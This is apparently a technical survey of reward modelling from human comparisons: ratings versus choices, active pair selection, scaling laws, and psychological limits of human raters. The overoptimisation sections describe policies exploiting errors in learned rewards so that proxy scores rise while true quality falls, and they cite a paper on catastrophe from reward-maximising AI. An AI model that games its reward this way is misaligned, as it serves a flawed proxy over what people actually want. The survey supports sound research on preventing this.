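When one response is rated "much better" than another, the target-gap method trains the reward model to score it at least three points higher. The weighting method instead counts the pair three times.

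A reward model trained on plain choices scored 1.5 points lower than one trained on helpfulness ratings, and weighting the choices by strength of preference reduced the difference to 0.3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. This fits the theory, since the strength of a preference is rough cardinal information. But the evidence is thin, because sampling error alone is about half a point per model with 2,985 test pairs, and using the strengths as target gaps between scores didn't help at all. Plain choices also did better than ratings on mathematics and coding (97.9 versus 95.8) and worse on safety (90.5 versus 94.6).

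The experiment collected twice as many ratings as choices, because each annotator rated both responses in a pair for helpfulness but chose between them only once. Annotators gave the ratings just before choosing, so the ratings may have influenced the choices.

Ratings and choices seem to complement each other, since the best result in the table comes from using both. One reason may be that a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. But ratings give a model's scores a fixed meaning. A model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 2. The scores of the best model trained on choices ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

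Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, then compared only hypotheses that the same scientist had rated and dropped ties. Five different ratings from one scientist give ten comparisons, and the scientist's overall harshness doesn't affect them. Lee and colleagues used a similar method, taking differences between ratings for the same prompt. But the conversion can't recover preferences between responses with equal ratings. In early tests at NVIDIA, converted ratings were worse training data for Bradley–Terry models than choices that annotators had made directly.

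Liu, Zeng and colleagues used choices because they considered it impractical to make human and AI labellers apply the same numerical standard.

### Evidence on interactions

It is easy to measure the interactions in a finished reward model, because the model answers value queries almost for free. A developer could write four versions of a response, confident or hesitant and correct or wrong, and combine their scores:

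r(confident, correct) − r(hesitant, correct) − r(confident, wrong) + r(hesitant, wrong)

Checking whether people have the same interaction takes more work. Raters would compare the confident and hesitant versions of the correct answer, then do the same for the wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the interaction is the difference between the two log odds. If raters are split almost evenly on each question, 32 answers per question give an estimate of the interaction with a standard error of 0.5. Testing all 435 pairs of attributes this way would take about 28,000 answers for a single prompt.

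Existing benchmarks provide only indirect evidence. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one when their styles vary. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report these results for an earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters and their own with 8 billion:

| Reward model | Accuracy with similar styles | Accuracy when the wrong response has the better style |
|---|---|---|
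| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The larger model's accuracy drops almost to chance when style favours the incorrect response. A reward with no interactions could produce this drop if it gave style nearly as much weight as correctness. The newer model's smaller drop could mean that it gives style less weight, or that it rewards good style mainly in correct responses, which would be an interaction. The scores fit both explanations because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response. To tell them apart, a developer would have to measure separately how much style changes the scores of correct and incorrect responses.

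Other reward models give separate scores for several attributes, which the developer must then combine. NVIDIA's model trained on all five attributes uses a weighted sum to produce a single reward, and it scored 92.4, compared with 93.0 for the model trained on helpfulness alone. If the attributes interacted strongly, adding up their scores might have reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 points. But the reward can include interactions even when the last step is a simple sum, because a network can build them into an individual score, for example by giving a confident error a lower correctness score than a hesitant one.

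The same applies to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. If a rubric's total is the sum of its items, the items can't interact. But one item can combine two attributes, such as "any statistic has a source", and a rubric written for a particular prompt can reflect interactions between the prompt and the response. LMUnit, a rubric-based model with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which gives a single overall score, scored 84.1. The two models differ in size, training data and method, so this comparison shows little about the value of interactions. None of these experiments directly tests whether reward models learn the interactions in people's preferences.

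### Choosing informative pairs

Developers could collect fewer human answers by asking only about pairs that would improve the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single model. They treat the roughly 512 weights in the last layer as uncertain and work out how far each could vary while still fitting the data. The method then generates several responses to a prompt, draws a plausible set of weights, and picks the response that scores highest under those weights. It pairs this response with another strong one, with the one that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, or with one that balances strength and uncertainty.

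They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters, using an existing reward model in place of human raters. The table compares the most accurate version of their method with random selection:

| Labelled pairs | Random selection | Best version of the method | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 |

Every version of the method beat random selection at both sizes. The method was also more accurate with 1,400 labels than random selection was with 3,500, but this is not reliable evidence of a saving of at least 60%, because random selection appeared to get worse with more labels. Cercola and colleagues measured savings in queries only on a mathematical test function. With five variables, their method reached the final error of an older query-selecting method 200 queries sooner than the older method did. It is unclear how many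 human labels the method would save for a language model.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chooses pairs in batches, so several people can answer at once. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It tracks which combinations of features earlier pairs have tested and selects new pairs that differ in ways those pairs did not cover. They report that this greatly reduced the number of queries in their experiments with almost no loss in performance. For a simpler version that doesn't select pairs, their bound on the total reward lost during training grows as d^1.5. Going from 30 separate attributes to 465 weights, to allow pairwise interactions, would raise that bound about 61-fold.

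Some recent systems select pairs for reasons other than saving human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues looked for pairs similar to ones their reward model got wrong, and had language models label them. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction, and for each correct one they retrieved fewer the more confident the model was. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a model that judges each pair eight times. Its developers started with about 109,000 pairs and reserved 5,000 that the model had judged correctly two to six times for the final stage of training. They needed the labels first to know which judgements were correct. This kind of selection can save computing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions people have to answer.

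The available responses also limit the choice of pairs. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), language models tend to give similar responses to the same prompt, which makes it harder to learn how people's preferences differ. If every available response to a question about a family dispute recommends compromise, no pair can show that a rater would have preferred different advice. The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, therefore uses responses generated to differ from one another.

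## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

A reward model that correctly predicts nearly every typical comparison can still be wrong about the responses of a policy trained to maximise the model's scores.

### When 1% of the scores are wrong

Suppose a reward model gives the wrong score to 1% of the 1,048,576 outcomes over 20 features, or about 10,500 of them. The effect of these errors depends on what the wrong scores are. If they are unrelated to the true utilities but have the same distribution as the correct scores, the outcome with the top score has only a 1% chance of being one of the errors.

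The result is very different if the wrong scores are more spread out. Suppose the true utilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 2. The model still predicts over 99% of comparisons between random outcomes. The table shows the average true utility of the highest-scoring outcome in a random sample:

| Outcomes searched | All scores correct | 1% of scores wrong |
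|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| All 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

A search through 100 outcomes rarely finds an error with a very high score. A search through every outcome almost certainly selects one, because the highest wrong score is about 7.7 and the highest correct score is about 4.9. The selected outcome is then no better, on average, than one picked at random. A learned reward can contain errors like these and still meet the guarantees for randomly drawn pairs.

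### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. To calculate it, they take responses from the new policy and average the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under the new policy than under the starting model. A simple way to optimise is best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100.

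Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated what happens when a developer maximises the reward minus β times this divergence. They measure a response's true quality by the share of the starting model's responses that it beats, and assume that the reward model's scores also run evenly from 0 to 1. The average quality of the policy's responses is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

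where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. With β = 0.01, the divergence is again 3.6, and a response with a score of 1 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one with a score of 0.9. Errors lower in the ranking therefore hardly matter:

| Reward model | Random pairs in the right order | Average quality after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 99% |
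| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 99% | 91% |
| Reverses the order of the other 90% | 19% | 99% |

The third model gets most comparisons wrong but still leads to a better policy than the second. Real reward models are unlikely to make mistakes in such a neat pattern, but the example shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy at the top of the ranking.

### Rewards that rise and then fall

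Tracking the true quality of a policy's responses throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher was always marked as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

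The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. This is called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward for best-of-n was close to

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). By this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

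They think the gold reward falls mainly because of responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores would make the gold reward rise more slowly, but not fall.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their size. Average accuracy may therefore be a useful guide to robustness when comparing models trained in similar ways.

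Other kinds of training show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from rubrics, the gold score on a test of difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. By step 600 it had dropped to about 28%, while the score being optimised had reached 72%.

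### How slowly the gain grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. If the developer has M comparisons and keeps the KL divergence at or below K, the policy's average reward can exceed the starting model's by at most

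σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the developer learns nothing about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the suitable responses that were compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

This limit grows very slowly. If p is 1, it is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. The formula also suggests that K should be about ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

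Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each amount of data. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The slow growth persisted when random errors changed a third of the labels.

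### Rare contexts and misleading answers

More comparisons may not help at all if raters' answers are misleading in the contexts that matter. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies this with two possible worlds, + and −. In a share α of contexts, the "hard" ones, the action that is better in one world is worse in the other. Everywhere else the two worlds have the same rewards, and answers to comparisons are coin tosses. The theorem is that a learner who sees n random contexts has an expected loss, in at least one of the worlds, of no less than

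(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from following the best policy for the wrong world, and ε is how far answers in hard contexts depart from 50/50. For small ε, κ is about 8ε², so the number of contexts needed grows in proportion to 1/(αε²). Gaikwad adds that if an oracle identifies the hard contexts, a majority vote of (1/2ε²) ln(γ/η) answers there reduces the expected loss to η.

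The paper's definition of bias contradicts the result about the oracle. Under this definition, raters choose the better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. Suppose A is better in world + and B in world −. In world +, raters choose A with probability ½ + ε. In world −, they choose B with probability ½ − ε, so they again choose A with probability ½ + ε. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them can show which world is real, even with the oracle. The lower bound remains true but is much too weak, because the loss in one of the worlds is always at least γ/2.

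Both results still hold if raters lean towards the better action in both worlds, but they then describe the effect of rare, weak evidence rather than bias. Suppose 1% of contexts are hard and raters choose the better action in them 60% of the time. Reducing the expected loss to 1% of γ takes at least 3,970 contexts. With the oracle, about 230 answers are enough, though the developer must screen about 23,000 contexts to find that many hard ones. If the same action is better in every hard context, a developer without the oracle could count the answers from all contexts, but would need about 2.3 million of them.

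If the raters have a real bias, the developer must also learn that they tend to answer wrongly in the hard contexts. This requires another source of evidence, such as a careful check of a few answers.

### Responses that the starting model rarely gives

A policy can learn only from judgements of generated responses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies prompts with exactly one correct response, where each query reveals whether a response is correct. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of queries needed to reduce the error to ε is roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε. For a target error of 1%, lowering α from 1% to one in a million multiplies the number of queries by about 5,000.

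If the starting model only guesses, a response of 20 steps with two options each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and each further step halves that chance. For a single prompt, 20 exact value queries on individual steps are enough to find the whole answer, while it could take over a million on complete responses. Comparing two wrong responses would reveal nothing about the right one.

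*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) leaves the starting model unchanged and chooses among its responses, each of which is either acceptable or not. If at least 10% of the responses to any prompt are acceptable, 46 candidates are enough to include an acceptable one 99% of the time. The method learns from judgements of earlier candidates to predict which of two responses is better, then uses these predictions to choose a response by tournament.

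A finite number of judgements is provably enough exactly when the "alignment dimension" of the possible reward functions is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which every way of choosing one acceptable response from each pair, with the other unacceptable, matches some possible reward function. For arbitrary rewards over 20 yes/no features and a single prompt, it is 524,288. If a response is acceptable whenever a 2-additive utility of those features exceeds some threshold, the dimension is at most 210.

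*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a very capable AI would need an impractical amount of information about people's preferences, and therefore an impractical number of comparisons. It proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that maximises a fixed reward over outcomes causes a catastrophe unless that reward contains a huge amount of this information. Random behaviour is fairly safe in the paper's model because serious harm takes skill. The paper recommends limiting the AI's capabilities.

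The main condition is that maximising the best reward function anyone could choose without information about these particular preferences would be far worse than behaving randomly. This may not hold if pretraining already provides a good guess about what people want.

### Asking about the policy's own responses

In the example with a million outcomes, the developer doesn't have to find all 10,500 errors. Typically only about 80 of them score higher than the best correctly scored outcome, and the search for high-scoring outcomes has already found those. A knockout tournament among the 200 highest-scoring outcomes would almost certainly include the best correctly scored outcome, and takes only 199 error-free comparisons.

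Developers can do something similar by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the optimisation into k such rounds adds an amount proportional to ln k to the final reward, assuming the constants in their formula stay the same. If every round needs as many comparisons as the first, 16 rounds need four times as many comparisons as four rounds but add only twice as much reward.

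*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. Overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger reduction in the number of comparisons needed at Google DeepMind. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it generates 16 responses and asks about the pair on which 100 variants of the reward model disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. They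 also project that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the older one, but this extends the older method's curve to 5,000 times as much data as they tested.

Savings like these depend on structure in the preferences. If rewards were independent, as in the model of Aouad and colleagues, M comparisons would cover at most 2M responses, however the developer chose them. When M is large, choosing pairs adaptively could then raise the gain by at most about 41% over the best fixed list of pairs that Aouad and colleagues describe.

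Comparing responses that are already excellent also helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model improve rubrics for health questions by looking for differences between sample responses. A policy trained on these rubrics beat a stronger model 22.4% of the time when the rubrics came from one pair of good responses, 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent responses.

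Limiting how far the policy moves requires no extra comparisons, but it also limits the gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the fall in true reward, with a proven upper bound on the reward lost by stopping early. A developer without such a rule can ask people to compare the latest policy's responses with those of an earlier version. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a drop from 50% to 45%.

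Fresh comparisons correct the reward model only if raters notice what is wrong with the new responses. The experiments by Gao, Aouad, Wolf, Asghari and their colleagues could not test this, because each used the same model to supply the labels and measure the results.

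## How human raters depart from agents with a fixed utility

Most of the counts so far assume an idealised respondent who has one stable utility, answers any number of questions, and gives values and comparisons that agree with each other. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but it still assumes a fixed utility, and the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in utility between the two options. Psychologists found evidence against some of these assumptions long before anyone trained a reward model.

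### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If someone with a fixed utility would choose one bet over another, they should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to break this rule. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
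- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safe bet 51% of the time, but they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

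Two more experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Prices | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

Students who named selling prices in the first experiment asked for $3.56 more than the average payoff of the long shots. Those who named buying prices offered about the average payoff, and fewer of them reversed. In the real-money experiment, the students made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Their prices still reversed over half of their safe choices.

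The choices were not just random. In the first experiment, 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight", and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. In the second, choices depended heavily on how much each bet could lose, while prices depended on how much it could win. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it for the bet's other features, but have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

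Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 500 to 650. Suppose the student owns the long shot and values it at 550. A trader could give the student the safe bet in exchange for it, buy the safe bet back for 400 points, and then sell the student the long shot for 550. The student would then own the same bet as before and have 150 fewer points.

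In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect among casino customers in Las Vegas, so it is not limited to students. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments intended to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes of method, though Cox and Grether later made them less common. In some experiments that gave people practice and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions. Raters of AI responses rarely see the consequences of their answers, so they have less opportunity to learn this way.

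In theory, a person's value answers for two outcomes always show which one they prefer. For these bets, though, a questioner who used prices to predict choices would have been wrong about a large share of them.

### Ratings and choices for the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for the same problem in judgements of language-model responses. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and independently compared pairs of responses, with "equal" as an option. For 500 pairs, the ratings and comparisons disagreed about 59% of the time.

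This figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, only one method gave a tie, and in just 14% did the two methods favour opposite responses. But that 14% is a third of the pairs where neither method gave a tie, and random choices would conflict in half of them. Some of these conflicts may also reflect disagreement between annotators. In one example, the annotators who compared the responses preferred a dense response to one they found dull, while those who rated them marked the dense response down for not following the instructions.

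The choice of method can affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They then measured how much this raised the win rate against a reference model, in percentage points:

| Training data | Gain when people compared responses | Gain when people rated responses |
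|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good if people judge the results by comparing them. If they judge by rating, the difference disappears.

AI judges, which supply most of the labels in some large datasets, are inconsistent too. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own comparisons 27.5% of the time, and a small Llama model's did so 39.7% of the time. When two responses get the same score, it isn't clear whether to trust the tie or the judge's direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, and asking it to compare the responses directly revealed real differences in quality. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that when two weaker judges scored responses almost equally,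 they often changed their choice when asked to compare the same responses again.

### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how stable people's choices are when they judge answers to their own questions. Participants took queries from their ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer as before in 51 (68%). They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With only 29 pairs in the second group, 59% is hard to distinguish from chance.

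Such instability limits how well any reward model can predict choices. Suppose each answer is an independent draw with fixed odds. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If repeated answers agree 68% of the time, even a model that knew everyone's exact odds could therefore predict at most 80% of answers. The sample is small, so the true ceiling could be between about 70% and 88%. The 76% accuracy of the linear utilities in the heart transplant study may be close to the best possible.

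In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to separate several reasons why raters' answers can be inconsistent or misleading. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Another may form a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out. A third may answer consistently but take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer means "informative". Repeating the question would not reveal this last problem.

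Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters with the least consistent answers from two datasets of human judgements. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were pure noise, the averages should have stayed about the same. But removing these raters also removes any genuine views that only they hold, so the filtered data isn't necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements are sound, especially when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether a response is politically neutral.

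People can also answer only a limited number of questions. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 researchers as they compared responses. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the responses came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they came from the same model. At the slower rate, the 240,000 comparisons estimated earlier for pairwise interactions among 30 attributes would take 41,600 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Raters can work faster, but they may then miss more.

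### Differences that raters don't notice

Suppose two medical answers are equally fluent, but one gives a dangerous dose. A rater who checks the dose would strongly prefer the other answer, but a rater who doesn't may choose at random or pick the longer one.

Some evidence suggests that raters give a lot of weight to features that are easy to see. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors lowered people's overall scores much less than refusals did. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, ahead of relevance to the prompt, although the survey of participants' priorities hadn't asked about length. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so this association doesn't prove that raters were mistaken.

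In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β(R(A) − R(B))

R is the reward the rater would assign after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β is how much of the difference in reward affects the choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. The default η covers everything else that favours one option, such as its position on the screen or its format. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is always 0 and β is always 1.

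Raters are less attentive when information is hard to obtain. Suppose the log odds of choosing the better response equal the reward gap multiplied by β, the rater's attention. A gap of 4 with β = 0.05 gives log odds of 0.2, so the better response wins 55% of the time. A gap of 0.2 with β = 1 gives the same result. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as small gaps, although the first may reflect a serious error that raters overlooked.

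### When no reward fits the choices

Xing gives a test for whether any reward can reproduce a set of choice frequencies under the Bradley–Terry model. For three options, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. They must do so because each is a difference between two rewards, and the differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

With more options, the same must hold around every cycle. If it does, every path of comparisons between two options gives the same answer, so we can set one option's reward to zero and find the others by adding up log odds along any path.

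If attention is the same for every pair, the choices pass the test, and the fitted reward is the true one multiplied by β. But the choices can also pass when the fitted reward is wrong. For example, if raters give every response a bonus for length, whatever they compare it with, the choices still pass, and the fitted reward includes the bonus.

When attention varies, the choices usually fail the test. Xing's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, no defaults, and a small number ε that sets the overall level of attention:

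| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better response wins if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the log odds around the cycle add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero, so no reward fits them all. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway, every pair appears equally often, and ε is small, the fit is close to ordinary least squares. With C's reward set to zero, A gets a reward of about 8ε/3 and B gets about 10ε/3, so the best response, A, comes second.

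This happens because the fitted model must match each response's total share of wins, so it ranks responses by their average win rate when the pairs appear equally often. With ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because raters so easily see B's advantage over C. More data of the same kind would not change the order. For small ε, A would come first only if the developer asked raters to compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. A knockout tournament decided by majority votes would choose A, given enough votes in each round.

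### What more answers cannot reveal

The problem is not limited to the Bradley–Terry model. Any rewards and attention levels β fit the data exactly if the default for each pair is set to the observed log odds minus β times the reward gap. This is true even of rewards that rank the responses backwards. Without independent information about attention or defaults, we can't infer anything certain about the rewards from the choices.

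Ruling out defaults lets us recover the ranking of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them. In the example, a reward of 100 for A fits the answers as well as a reward of 2 if attention is lower for the two pairs that include A. We can infer the gaps from how often raters make mistakes only if we know how attention differs between pairs, or that it is the same for all of them.

Low attention also makes answers less informative. Suppose we know β and the size of the gap δ between A and B, but not which is better. To identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error, we need at least 3.24/(β²δ²) answers, however we analyse them. If δ is 1, that is 324 answers when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. For an error rate of α, the bound is 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²).

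Choosing questions adaptively doesn't avoid this problem if raters' attention stays the same, and might make it worse. Methods that choose the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes could ask many questions about pairs that raters can't judge, because an even split in the answers looks the same whether the responses are equally good or raters can't see the difference.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

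Xing looked for such cycles in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where the options are whole language models instead of single responses. Xing removed ties, which were 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The analysis splits the log odds into a part that some reward can reproduce and a cyclic part that no reward can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. If a single reward had generated the votes, chance would have produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

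A single reward doesn't fit these votes exactly, but it comes very close. After a correction for chance, the best reward loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The misfit is also no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side.

Xing does not treat the cycles as proof of limited attention. The votes combine many people and prompts, which can create cycles without any inattention. The cyclic part was largest for coding prompts, which Xing expects to be the hardest to evaluate, but that result was not significant by itself. Mathematics prompts, which one might also expect to be hard to judge, showed no excess.

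### Several raters and one reward

Three raters can each be consistent and still produce a cycle in the majority preference. Suppose they rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this case, known as the Condorcet paradox, to show that no reward model can represent some majority preferences. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three responses the same reward.

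A single reward can be misleading even if the majority preferences form no cycle. Suppose three raters rank the responses A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. Most raters rank A first, so it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But all five prefer B to C, which gives B an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for A, and the fitted reward ranks B first. B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without C in the data, A would have the higher reward, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other responses the developer included.

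The fitted gap between two responses also reflects how many raters chose each one, not how strongly they preferred it. If 90% of raters slightly prefer one response and 10% strongly prefer the other, the model fits a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the first. It would fit the same gap if the 90% had the strong preference. As in the negotiation between two agents, comparisons don't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

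Raters often disagree. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% for MT-Bench and 66% for AlpacaFarm, two sets of judgements about chatbot responses. In Bansal and colleagues' data, a fourth annotator agreed with the combined label of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Feng and colleagues also showed people pairs of similar responses in both orders, and the verdict changed in 33% of cases. Different people saw the two orders, so this figure includes disagreement between them.

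These rates don't measure how much people's values differ, because much of the disagreement between raters could come from unstable answers. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, though the tasks are too different to compare the rates directly. To separate unstable answers from differences in values, a developer would need several people to judge each pair and some of them to judge it twice.

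Collecting many ratings of the same response at least shows how much opinions vary. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found the response mediocre or that half loved it and half hated it, and a developer needs more than one rating per response to tell the difference. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

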